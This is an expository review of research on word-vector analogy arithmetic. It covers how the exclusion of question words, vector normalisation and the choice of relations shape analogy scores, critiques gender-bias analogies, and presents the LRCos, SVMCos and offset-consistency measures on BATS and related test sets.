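Rogers and colleagues grouped the 98,000 questions of BATS by within-pair similarity and computed 3CosAdd's accuracy for each group, excluding the question words as usual.

| Cosine between b and b* | GloVe: share of questions (%) | GloVe: accuracy (%) | word2vec: share of questions (%) | word2vec: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
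| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 27.2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 18.4 | 57.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3 | 77.3 | 9.7 | 78.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 | 1.3 | 83.5 |

With GloVe, questions with a within-pair similarity above 0.6 make up less than a quarter of the total but about three-fifths of the correct answers. With word2vec, accuracy is under 3 per cent for every group below 0.4. The rule can fail when b and b* are far apart, even if the relation between them is clear to a human.

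This fits the pattern across types of relation. GloVe scored 59.5 per cent on inflections, where the two words are forms of one word, and 8.2 per cent on derivations such as *happy : happiness* and *govern : government*, where the new word belongs to a different part of speech and occurs in different contexts. (The main text of the paper prints these two scores as 0.59 and 0.08 per cent. The appendix has the right figures.)

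Rogers and colleagues found that the pattern in the table, where accuracy rises with within-pair similarity, also holds for 3CosMul and for LRCos, a method that does not use offsets. LRCos learns from example pairs what the class of answers looks like (female words, say), then picks the word closest to b among those that seem to belong to the class. Its accuracy rises from 1.8 per cent in the lowest similarity group to 88.5 per cent at 0.8–0.9. High within-pair similarity could be a sign of a clean relation rather than a confound, since king and queen should have close vectors if they differ only in gender. But because nearby answers are easier to find by any of these methods, finding them is weak evidence for constant offsets in particular.

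LRCos is also the only one of the three methods that doesn't need the question words excluded. On BATS it scored 44.3 per cent with them excluded and 44.7 per cent with them allowed. Another advantage over 3CosAdd is that it learns from many example pairs instead of one.

Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the answer, b*, had a more crowded neighbourhood, although they had expected crowding to make it harder to pick out. They measured crowding by the similarity between b* and its fifth-nearest neighbour. With GloVe, accuracy was 11 per cent where that similarity was 0.4–0.5 and 44 per cent where it was 0.6–0.7. They have no firm explanation, but isolated words may also be far from b.

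A small experiment with the prefix *re-* changes only the example pair. The question is always *marry : ?* and the right answer is always *remarry*, so the similarity between the two words stays fixed. Of the ten example pairs listed, only *apply : reapply* leads to *remarry*. Three lead to *marries* and three to *marrying*, while *tell : retell* gives *betrothed*, *acquire : reacquire* gives *fiancée* and *engage : reengage* gives *eloped*. The offsets for "do it again" therefore differ enough from verb to verb to change the answer. The margins are small. With *invest : reinvest*, *marries* scored 0.59 and *remarry* 0.57. The experiment covers one prefix and one target verb, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

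Input exclusion can also make a right answer impossible. The answer to *blood : red :: snow : ?* is *white*, which the rule can return. The answer to *snow : white :: sugar : ?* is also *white*, but the rule excludes it because it appears in the question. In BATS this affects relations between things and their colours, countries and their languages, and animals and their young or their shelters. With GloVe, accuracy generally rises with the similarity between a* and b*, reaching about 60 per cent at 0.6–0.8, then falls to 10 per cent for questions where the two are nearly or exactly the same word. Those are only about 0.6 per cent of the questions, so the loss hardly changes the overall score, but it matters much more if someone interprets such a wrong answer as a fact about the vectors.

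### Normalised vectors and flattened plots

Schluter also objects to the usual step of normalising the vectors, which means scaling each one to length 1 before the test. Normalising doesn't change the cosine between two words, but it does change the point b + a* − a, because it removes the extra influence that longer vectors have on the result. If king's vector in the invented example were twice as long, its direction would stay the same, but the point would move to (2, 1, 1.6, 0) and the point's cosine with king would rise from 0.86 to 0.96.

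The GloVe vectors she tested vary considerably in length. Those with 300 entries have an average length of about 5, with a variance of 1.5. Her percentages for the Google set show the effect of each choice.

| Entries per vector | Standard test | Not normalised | Question words allowed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 49.9 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| 300 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 19.4 | 25.9 |

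Schluter concludes that much of the success on analogies comes from normalising the vectors, which collapses the vocabulary onto a sphere. This fits the vectors with 50 entries, which lose more than half their score without normalisation. Vectors with 300 entries lose under 7 points, compared with 52 when the question words are allowed as answers. Normalising is also easier to justify in principle, since it gives the program no information about the answer.

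The comparison between vector lengths is more worrying. Longer vectors do better on the standard score, but the vectors with 300 entries do worst of the three on the honest score. The two scores therefore rank the vectors differently for how regular their geometry is, and a researcher who tuned the vectors on the standard score would make the honest score worse.

Schluter argues more generally that training gives us no reason to expect analogies. Training groups similar words together, such as *Dane* with *Frenchman* and *Danish* with *French*, but she sees no reason why the positions inside one group should match those inside the other. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity among the nationalities unchanged but break the analogy between *Danish : Dane* and *French : Frenchman*.

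This argument works against anyone who infers analogies from good scores on similarity tests, but it is weaker as an account of training. Skip-gram trains each word's vector to predict the words near it, and *Dane* presumably occurs near *Copenhagen* more often than *Frenchman* does, so the swap would make the model's predictions worse.

Her warning about pictures, such as Mikolov and colleagues' plot of countries and capitals, is easier to accept. These plots use principal component analysis, which projects the chosen points onto the two directions along which they vary most. If the points form a cluster of countries and a cluster of capitals, one of those directions will tend to run from one cluster to the other. The lines joining the pairs then look parallel because they all cross the same gap, whether or not each country's offset leads to its own capital.

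### Gender stereotypes and the forbidden answer

Research on prejudice in word vectors brought the exclusion rule to public attention. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy produced with the Google News vectors. Another analogy from the same vectors was that father is to doctor as mother is to nurse. The researchers worried that a search engine using such vectors might rank a male computer scientist's web page above a woman's when the pages differed only in the name.

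A question like "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" already contains a choice of profession. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a search that did not depend on such choices, so they started with only the words *she* and *he* and looked for pairs that differ in the same way. Their rule, as Nissim and colleagues state it, gives every pair of words x and y the score

cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

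The program then lists the pairs with the highest scores. The first part of the score compares only directions, as PairDirection does. The distance limit makes sure that the two words are related. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or a cosine of 0.5, which is closer than two random words would be. Before the search, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases and removed those with capital letters, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377.

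Ten American crowd-workers judged each resulting analogy. At least half considered *sewing–carpentry*, *nurse–surgeon* and *softball–baseball* stereotypes. Other analogies were harmless, such as *queen–king*, *sister–brother* and *convent–monastery*.

Nissim and colleagues argue that analogies are a bad way to show prejudice in word vectors, though they do not deny that it exists. Their objection is that the standard rule forbids the unprejudiced answer. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the obvious fair answer is *doctor*, which the rule excludes because it appears in the question. They repeated the well-known questions with 3CosAdd on the same Google News vectors.

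| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The rule of Bolukbasi and colleagues has the same restriction built into its formula. If x and y are both *doctor*, their difference is zero, so the pair scores 0 and ends up at the bottom of the list. The analogy in their title came from 3CosAdd, not from this rule. *Computer programmer* is the 57,255th most frequent entry in the Google vocabulary, so the rule's cut-off at 50,000 had removed it.

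The answers given by the rule of Bolukbasi and colleagues also depend on its distance limit and vocabulary size. Nissim and colleagues varied both when asking for the woman's counterpart to *man : doctor*. The original settings gave *midwife*, a vocabulary of 25,000 words gave *nurse*, and one of 100,000 gave *gynecologist*. The small vocabularies with a limit of 0.8 gave *doctors*, which is hardly a stereotype. Questions like these have no list of correct answers that could be used to tune the settings.

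There is a strong case against using the doctor analogies as evidence of prejudice, but the table above does not show that the vectors are free of it. When the question words are allowed as answers, the procedure nearly always returns one of them, whatever the relation. Nissim and colleagues give the example "man is to king as woman is to king". If returning *doctor* showed that the vectors treat men and women alike as doctors, returning *king* would show that they treat them alike as kings. The fair answer cannot appear when the question words are excluded, and it appears regardless of what the vectors contain when they are allowed, so neither version of the question can measure how much prejudice there is.

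The way researchers chose which answers to report made things worse. Nissim and colleagues examined *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), in which Thomas Manzini and co-workers searched for analogies about race and religion. In the first version, Manzini's group accidentally reversed the question, pairing *caucasian* with *criminal*. They still found an answer that looked like prejudice against black people, because they chose it from a list of several candidates. A search that offers enough candidates and allows free choice among them will support almost any conclusion. The group corrected the mistake and later changed the list of questions. In the final version, one reported answer ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 3CosAdd.

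Better evidence comes from comparing similarities directly. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by their position along the direction from *he* to *she*. At the female end were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *librarian*, and at the male end *maestro*, *skipper*, *protégé* and *philosopher*. For a word w of length 1, this position is

w · (she − he) / ‖she − he‖ = [cos(w, she) − cos(w, he)] / ‖she − he‖,

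so the ranking records how much closer each occupation is to *she* than to *he*. The program does not search for an answer, no word is off limits, and the result does not require any other pair of words to have the same offset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the closeness of *nurse* to *woman* does not by itself show bias, since nurses are human and *nurse* is also fairly close to *man*. If a word's definition does not mention gender, unequal distances to *man* and *woman* are the sign of bias. They found that *doctor* is closer to *man* than to *woman*, and crowd-workers agreed that such inequalities match common stereotypes. Comparing distances can also detect associations that counting phrases gets wrong. *Male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, because writers mention what is unusual, but the vector for *nurse* is still closer to the female words.

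As further evidence that word vectors contain human prejudices, Nissim and colleagues cite Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), Garg and co-workers (2018), and Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who called the analogies "party tricks". They single out Caliskan's group for checking its results against the actual numbers of men and women in each occupation.

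## Which relations the arithmetic gets right

An overall score on the analogy test also depends on which questions the test contains. In the Google set, a program could score 76 per cent by correctly answering every question about capitals, American cities and six inflections, such as plurals and past tenses. It could get that score even with every question about gender, currencies, nationalities, adverbs and opposites wrong.

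Accuracy also varies greatly between relations. With a window of five words, Linzen found that 3CosAdd scored between 13 and 90 per cent, depending on the relation. Capitals and comparatives did well and currencies and adverbs did badly, so whether a relation is semantic or syntactic is a poor guide to how well the arithmetic will work. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) compared the usual average over questions with one that gives each of the 14 relations equal weight. With equal weighting, the score fell from 79.6 to 67.8 per cent for its GloVe vectors and from 75.1 to 66.6 per cent for its skip-gram vectors.

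### Forty relations in four groups

Equal weights can't make up for relations that the test leaves out. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, designed BATS to cover a wider range. It has ten relations in each of four groups: inflection, derivation (making new words with prefixes and suffixes), encyclopedic facts, and dictionary relations such as synonyms, opposites, kinds and parts. (The paper prints a total of 99,200 questions, but 50 pairs per relation give only 98,000.)

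BATS was also designed to avoid two weaknesses of the older tests. The Google set includes pairs like *walk : walks*, where both words can be nouns or verbs, so the grammatical relations in BATS exclude words that a standard dictionary database lists under more than one part of speech. When a question has several good answers, such as *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*, BATS accepts any of them.

GloVe vectors trained on five billion words solved 80.4 per cent of the Google set but only 28.5 per cent of BATS. The best count vectors tested, a table of PMI values compressed to 1,000 columns, reached 22.1 per cent on BATS. The table gives their accuracy on each relation, using 3CosAdd with the question words excluded. The group averages are calculated from the individual scores.

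| Group | Average | Accuracy by relation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 45 | student : students 71, follow : following 71, strong : stronger 61, strong : strongest 57, wife : wives 50, follow : follows 37, follow : followed 32, following : followed 30, follows : followed 25, following : follows 20 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 20 | Athens : Greece 77, Bolivia : Spanish 28, actor : actress 25, York : Yorkshire 18, blood : red 18, Lincoln : president 15, Lincoln : American 10, dog : bark 3, cat : kitten 2, fox : den 0 |
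| Dictionary relations | 11 | up : down 33, clean : dirty 19, sofa : couch 16, cry : scream 12, cat : feline 10, bag : pouch 8, sea : water 5, plum : fruit 4, car : engine 3, player : team 0 |
| Derivation | 10 | create : recreate 24, usual : usually 18, able : unable 13, same : sameness 13, argue : argument 12, continue : continuation 10, used : overused 8, allow : allowable 4, provide : provider 2, life : lifeless 0 |

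Nine of the forty relations score below 5 per cent, and inflectional relations account for more than half of all correct answers. Capitals score nearly three times as high as the next-best encyclopedic relation. The arithmetic gets the male–female relation, which covers pairs like king and queen, right only a quarter of the time. GloVe scored higher overall, but its high and low scores fell on largely the same relations.

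Some of these failures follow from the relation itself. Lincoln is not the only American in the list, so the offsets can't all be the same, as with Sacramento and San Diego. Exact synonyms can't share one offset either, because if *sofa : couch* is a valid pair, so is *couch : sofa*, whose offset points the opposite way. A constant offset could fit both only if it were zero, which would make the two words' vectors identical. Synonyms probably score as high as 16 per cent because their vectors are close together.

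Neither argument explains why *life : lifeless* fails. Gladkova and her co-authors suspect that some of the derivations, including this one, score poorly partly because their words are rare. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because words like *provider* are about as common in their corpus as words like *actress*, yet analogies with the former score 2 per cent and analogies with the latter 25 per cent.

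Near neighbours of the question words also cause errors. For *cherry : red :: potato : ?*, the count vectors gave *potatoes* instead of *brown*. Gladkova and colleagues suggest excluding other forms of the question words from the possible answers too. That would help a program solve analogies, but it would make the score even weaker evidence of where the resulting vector lies.

Changing the window size or vector length did not remove the differences between relations. Gladkova's group tried context windows of two to eight words on either side, and every relation, grammatical or not, did best with two to four. Accuracy at identifying someone's nationality fell from 19 per cent with a window of two to 3 per cent with a window of four, while accuracy on past tenses improved. Longer vectors helped about half the relations, but for 40 per cent, accuracy peaked between 200 and 1,100 entries. Once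 vectors are long enough to capture a relation, extra entries may add noise.

### Dictionary relations in English and German

BATS took most of its dictionary group from the SemEval-2012 test, in which programs rank given pairs instead of searching for a word. The task description, *Measuring Degrees of Relational Similarity* (2012), treats similarity between relations as a matter of degree. Even with this more forgiving design, no competing system did best on every relation.

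Köper, Scheible and Schulte im Walde (2015), in *Multilingual Reliability and "Semantic" Structure of Continuous Word Spaces*, tested open questions about dictionary relations in two languages. They trained word2vec's continuous bag-of-words model on 7.9 billion words of English web text and the same amount of German. For the new questions, they asked crowd-workers for opposites, synonyms and broader terms, and kept a pair only if at least four of ten workers gave the same answer. They scored the vectors with 3CosMul, the rule that multiplies similarities. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the expected word came first and the percentage for which it was among the first ten.

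| Relation | English, first | English, top ten | German, first | German, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite adjectives | 11.6 | 25.5 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| Opposite verbs | 1.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Opposite nouns | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Synonymous nouns | 4.3 | 29.1 | 5.9 | 27.3 |
| Noun and broader term | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

The same English vectors scored 83.3 per cent on the Google set's gender questions and 95.4 per cent on its comparatives, so poor training is not the explanation. They also contain a good deal of information about synonyms. On 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from a test of English for foreign students, choosing the option with the most similar vector out of four gave the right answer 96.2 per cent of the time.

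Some of the analogy questions, such as *screech : whisper :: ink : erase*, are hard for people too, but many of the errors have a clear pattern. For the opposite of *unknown*, the arithmetic gave *undetermined*, which means nearly the same thing. For the broader term for a chair in German, it gave the word for a wooden chair. Köper and colleagues found that wrong answers to such questions were most often synonyms, as one would expect from a rule that selects similar words.

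German scores were also lower on most of the Google questions, which three people had checked after translation. The semantic score was 68.8 per cent in English and 42.4 in German, and the syntactic score was 81.9 in English and 48.4 in German. German has several forms for each adjective, so *faster* can be *schneller*, *schnellere* or *schnelleren*, among others, and only one counts as correct. When Köper's group reduced all words to their dictionary forms, German accuracy on nationality adjectives rose from 40.3 to 85.1 per cent, about the same as in English, so the low German score for that relation came from the number of word forms. Questions matching American cities to their states scored 67.5 per cent in English and 17.7 in German, probably because German websites mention those cities less.

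### Biomedical terms and the assumptions behind a question

In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) built a test called BMASS from the Unified Medical Language System, an expert-maintained database of medical concepts and the relations between them. BMASS has 25 relations with 50 pairs each, which combine into 61,250 questions. The relations include a drug and its trade name, a gene and the protein it encodes, and a disease and its cause. The researchers scored five sets of vectors, all trained on the abstracts of biomedical papers.

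Average accuracy was between 8 and 12 per cent, depending on the vectors. A few relations, such as a drug and its salt form, exceeded 50 per cent, while others, such as an anatomical part and its whole, stayed below 5 per cent. 3CosAdd, 3CosMul and PairDirection gave nearly the same results, which was not the case on the Google set.

Most terms in the biomedical test are phrases, and the vector for a phrase was the average of its words' vectors, so the top answers could be phrases that merely shared a word with the question. One question about *intravenous immunoglobulins* used *aspirin* in its example pair, and the top answers were *aspirin prophylaxis* and other phrases containing *aspirin*. Phrases are probably not the main problem, though. Three relations had at least 100 questions with only single-word terms, and on these the vectors did slightly better for two relations and worse for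 the third.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe three assumptions behind the usual test and argue that these often do not hold in real data, including the data in earlier tests.

- There is a single right answer. Flu can cause nausea, but fever goes with both cough and light-headedness, so a test that lists these as separate questions guarantees at least one error.
- The two pairs are related in the same way and no other. In *brother : sister :: husband : wife*, both pairs go from male to female, but the first two are siblings and the second two are married. Each offset may reflect both facts.
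- The example pair is informative enough to identify the answer. The stone is part of an apricot, but knowing this doesn't help anyone choose between a trumpet's mouthpiece, valves and slide.

Some of the low scores in the dictionary tests are therefore due to the questions, though it is hard to tell how much. BMASS allows a check on the first assumption, that each question has a single right answer. About 16,000 of its questions have more than one, and accepting all of them raised average accuracy by no more than about a point, so the single-answer rule explains very little of the failure on that set. Using several example answers instead of one had mixed effects. With GloVe vectors, it cut accuracy on one relation from 49 to 24 per cent because the right word slipped from first place to just below it, although the average ranking of the correct answers did not change.

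### Averaged offsets and word classes

A low score can mean that the vectors lack a relation, or that 3CosAdd fails to find it. Drozd and his co-authors separated the two possibilities by keeping the vectors fixed and changing the method.

Their simpler method, 3CosAvg, replaces the offset of one example pair with the average offset of many. For m example pairs, it returns the word closest to

b + (1/m) [(a*₁ − a₁) + … + (a*ₘ − aₘ)].

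Averaging over several pairs reduces the influence of anything peculiar to one pair, such as queen's association with a rock band. They believed nobody had tried this before, although Mikolov and colleagues had averaged ten pairs in 2013.

The LRCos method replaces the question "What is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" with "Which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?"

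1. Take the answers of the known pairs (*Tokyo*, *Beijing* and so on) as positive examples. Take the first words of those pairs (*Japan*, *China*) and an equal number of random words as negative examples.
2. Train a logistic regression on these examples. This is a simple classifier that gives every word x in the vocabulary a probability P(x) of belonging to the class, here the class of capitals.
3. Multiply P(x) by cos(x, b), the word's similarity to *France*, and return the word with the highest product.

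The invented example in which queen has 0.8 on the fourth axis shows how this can help. In that example, king − man + woman is closest to king. Suppose a classifier trained on other pairs gives a probability of being a female word of 0.95 to woman, 0.9 to queen and 0.05 to both king and man. The similarities to king are 1 for king, 0.81 for queen, 0.77 for man and 0.62 for woman. Multiplying each word's similarity by its probability gives 0.73 for queen, 0.59 for woman, 0.05 for king and 0.04 for man, so queen ranks first with no word excluded.

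Drozd and colleagues held out two pairs of each BATS relation at a time, learned the relation from the other 48 and tested it on those two. Their results are again in per cent.

| BATS group | Vectors | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | skip-gram | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| | GloVe | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| | counts | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.2 |
| Encyclopedic facts | skip-gram | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
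| | GloVe | 31.5 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| | counts | 18.5 | 30.0 | 39.3 |
| Derivation | skip-gram | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| | GloVe | 10.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| | counts | 9.8 | 13.0 | 30.4 |
| Dictionary relations | skip-gram | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| | GloVe | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| | counts | 10.1 | 12.2 | 18.0 |

The fairest comparison for LRCos is 3CosAvg, since 3CosAdd uses only one example pair. With the skip-gram vectors, LRCos gains most on derivation, where it triples 3CosAvg's score. Drozd's group says the gains on dictionary relations are small because the answers don't form a clear class. Words ending in *-ness* do form one, but synonyms can be nouns, verbs or adjectives.

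The scores may overstate LRCos's accuracy on some relations. When *Lincoln : American* is held out, the classifier has probably still been trained on *American*, which is presumably the answer to other pairs too. This overlap can't explain the gains on inflection or derivation, where nearly every pair has its own answer.

Changing the method can also change which vectors score best. On the Google set, GloVe beat the count vectors by 79.6 to 58.1 per cent with 3CosAdd, but the count vectors came out slightly ahead with LRCos, by 74.6 to 73.7. A benchmark that used only 3CosAdd would therefore have missed many of the relations in the count vectors.

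Russian is harder because a noun's ending changes with its role in the sentence. *Pride and Prejudice* has about 7,300 different word forms in English and 17,900 in Russian translation. Drozd's group made 50 pairs for each of six changes of case, such as *yaponets* (a Japanese man) to *yapontsem* (by a Japanese man). With count vectors, 3CosAdd scored 18.0 per cent, 3CosAvg scored 19.2 and LRCos scored 43.1.

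One error particular to LRCos is putting the right ending on the wrong verb, as when it returned *realizes* for the *-s* form of *happen*. Some wrong answers win by a tiny margin. For Johnny Depp's occupation, *screenwriter* scored 0.36 and *actor* 0.35. Words with two meanings also cause errors. Given that a group of crows is a *murder*, 3CosAdd returned *killing* for a group of fish.

### Separating hyperplanes

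In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) revived the idea of moving from one word to another, but learned the direction differently. Their method, SVMCos, looks for a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet that divides a room in two, with the first words of the known pairs on one side and their answers on the other.

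1. Fit the hyperplane that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups, tolerating some errors. Count 20 close neighbours of the first words as members of the first group, so that the method also learns to avoid them.
2. Take the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing towards the answers.
3. Move from b in that direction. The length of the step is the 25th percentile of the distances between the words of the known pairs, so most real pairs are further apart than this.
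4. Score each word by its cosine with the point reached, multiplied by the class probability from LRCos.

Kennedy's group tested this on BATS with 19 published sets of vectors, holding out one pair at a time and excluding no words from the search. They measured F1, which combines how many of the correct answers a method finds with how high it ranks them. Answers below first place can therefore raise the score, so it is not comparable with the accuracies above. SVMCos had the highest F1 on all 19 sets. With the Google News vectors it scored 0.58, against 0.54 for LRCos and 0.35 for 3CosAvg. Without the class probability, SVMCos still scored 0.51, while LRCos, which then only looks for the words nearest to b, fell to 0.20.

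Two small neural networks trained to predict the position of the answer were more flexible but did no better, scoring between 0.06 and 0.19 on every set of vectors. With only 49 examples per relation, they may have had too little data.

Kennedy and colleagues also report that the average cosine between offsets was only 0.05 to 0.11, so the offsets were close to perpendicular on average. Averaging them can still help. Suppose that all offsets have length 1 and that any two have a cosine of 0.1. The average of 50 then has length √((1 + 49 × 0.1)/50), about 0.34, and its cosine with a new offset is 0.1/0.34, about 0.29, almost three times the cosine for a single example.

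But the shared part may be nothing more than the general difference between the two classes of words. The average offset in 3CosAvg is equal to

(average of a*₁ … a*ₘ) − (average of a₁ … aₘ),

so it does not depend on which answer belongs to which word. Pairing France with Tokyo, Japan with Beijing and China with Paris gives exactly the same vector as the correct pairs. The LRCos classifier and the SVMCos hyperplane ignore the pairing too. Methods that would learn the same direction or class from mismatched pairs cannot support the parallel-offset claim.

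Once a method has learned to look for capitals, it identifies Paris by its closeness to France. This is enough to support the claim that relations can be recovered from word vectors, because the methods find the right partner for words they were not trained on. The claim holds well for inflection, moderately for facts and derivation, and poorly for dictionary relations.

These results give little support to the nearest-word claim. LRCos never moves away from b. SVMCos adds one constant step for each relation and rarely returns the starting word, so it is the closest of these methods to the original idea. But its step is a direction chosen to separate two classes, and it works because it raises the cosine with the right answers and lowers the cosine with nearby wrong words. In straight-line distance, the point it reaches is usually further from the answer than b was.

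## Measuring the directions between word pairs

LRCos and SVMCos ignore which words are paired with each other. Testing whether the correct pairing matters requires measuring the offsets themselves and comparing correct pairs with incorrect ones, as Fournier and colleagues did in 2020. They first split up the score that 3CosAdd gives the right answer, to see how much of it comes from the offsets.

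### Three parts of the analogy score

If all word vectors have length 1, 3CosAdd picks the word with the largest dot product with b + o_a. For the right answer, this dot product is

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b*.

Since b* is b + o_b, the second term splits again:

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b.

The first term, b · b*, is the within-pair similarity. The second, o_a · o_b, is large when both offsets are long and point the same way, and it is the only term relevant to the parallel-offset claim. The last term, o_a · b, does not contain b*, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and cannot affect which word scores highest.

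Fournier and colleagues averaged each term for each of the 40 BATS relations, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The offset term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b and b* have a cosine of 0.6 and that the two offsets are equally long and have a cosine of 0.3. The squared length of an offset between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos(b, b*), here 0.8, so o_a · o_b is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Leaving out the last term, which is the same for every word, b* scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. Another word that is closer to b, with a cosine of 0.7, but whose offset from b is at right angles to o_a, scores only 0.7. Adding o_a therefore helps to pick b* over this closer word. But b itself scores 1, its cosine with itself, so the same offsets can give a correct or a wrong answer depending on whether the rule excludes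 b.

### The 60-degree condition

Linzen's skip-gram vectors returned b in 93 per cent of cases when the question words were allowed, and the decomposition explains why. For unit vectors, b* beats b only if (b + o_a) · (b* − b) is positive, which means that

o_a · o_b + b · o_b > 0.

The second term, cos(b, b*) − 1, is the negative of the cosine distance between the two words, so it is always negative. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the similarity of the offsets has to make up for the distance between b and b*. They find that b and b* usually have such similar lengths that the condition is also a good approximation for vectors that have not been scaled to length 1.

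A little more algebra turns this into a condition on the angle, which the paper does not state. The cosine distance between two unit vectors is half the squared length of their offset, so b · o_b = −‖o_b‖²/2. With θ for the angle between the two offsets, b* beats b only if

‖o_a‖ cos θ > ‖o_b‖ / 2.

The component of the example pair's offset in the direction from b to b* must therefore be more than half the distance from b to b*. If the two offsets are equally long, cos θ must be above 0.5, so the angle between them must be under 60 degrees.

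The measured cosines are far below 0.5. For the same word2vec vectors, the average cosine between two offsets of one relation is 0.295 for inflections (an angle of about 73 degrees), 0.198 for encyclopedic facts (79 degrees), 0.156 for derivations (81 degrees) and 0.031 for dictionary relations (88 degrees). Individual pairs vary, so some questions meet the condition, but a typical one does not.

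A long example offset can make up for a wide angle. At a cosine of 0.295, b* beats b if the example offset is at least 1.7 times as long as the offset from b to b*. But if b* beats b in one question and a* beats a in the question with the two pairs swapped, multiplying the two conditions gives cos² θ > 1/4, so the angle must be under 60 degrees. At wider angles, at most one of the two questions can have the right answer, so a relation whose offsets all met at such angles could never have an honest score above 50 per cent. For a correct answer, b* also has to beat a* and the rest of the vocabulary.

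This helps with the disagreement about whether the offsets are too short. Fournier and colleagues argue that they are not, because offsets of the same relation have similar lengths. If o_b is long enough to lead from b to b*, then o_a is too, so the problem must be its direction. Doubling the step would lower the cosine needed to beat b from 0.5 to 0.25, but each added step also raises the score of a* by ‖o_a‖²/2. In the invented example, a* gains 0.4 per step, while b* gains 0.24 plus o_a · b. If o_a · b is close to zero, a longer step will tend to replace one wrong answer, b, with another, a*.

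Fournier and colleagues draw a further conclusion from how often b is the closest word to b + o_a. If b is closer than every other word in the vocabulary, the offset cannot be leading towards any of them. The offsets are about as long as the word vectors, so adding o_a moves the point a long way from b, but into a part of the space with no words close by.

### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

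An average cosine of 0.295 is too small to support the nearest-word claim, but it could still be a sign of regularity, because two random directions in a 300-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Fournier and colleagues proposed two measures for judging how large a cosine has to be to indicate regularity.

The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of one relation. If u_i is the offset of the i-th pair, scaled to length 1, and there are N pairs,

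OCS = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ u_i · u_j, summed over all i ≠ j.

The OCS is 1 if all offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions. The four cosines above are OCS values, averaged over the ten relations in each group.

The offset between a mismatched pair, such as France and Beijing, also runs from a country to a capital, so a high OCS does not show that the offsets depend on the correct pairing. The pairing consistency score (PCS) therefore compares the true pairs with mismatched ones.

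1. Compute the cosine between every two true offsets of the relation. Fifty pairs give 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words, so that no word keeps its own partner. Compute the cosines between these false offsets.
3. Measure how well the two groups of cosines can be told apart, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen false one.
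4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and take the average.

A PCS of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every false one. A score of 0.5 means there is no difference, and a score below 0.5 means the true offsets are less parallel than the false ones.

In the invented example with king and queen, adding the rock band to queen's vector lowers the OCS from 0.96 to 0.52 but leaves the PCS at 1, because the true pairs still have a higher cosine than the mismatched ones. PCS therefore tests the parallel-offset claim but does not measure how close the offsets are to parallel.

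For the word2vec vectors, PCS was 0.851 for inflections, 0.679 for derivations, 0.559 for encyclopedic facts and 0.539 for dictionary relations. The parallel-offset claim holds clearly for inflections and moderately for derivations. It barely holds for the two semantic groups, where a true cosine is higher than a false one about 55 times in 100.

### Random pairs with parallel offsets

Fournier and colleagues then measured OCS and PCS on artificial relations with no correct pairing. One kind kept the word lists of a BATS relation but shuffled the partners. Another joined the first words of one relation to the second words of a different one, for example singular nouns to past-tense verbs. Others replaced the first words, the second words or both with random vocabulary. The team made ten versions of each kind. PCS was within 0.001 of 0.5 for all of them, as it should be, but the OCS values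 were more surprising.

| Pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic facts | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Partners shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
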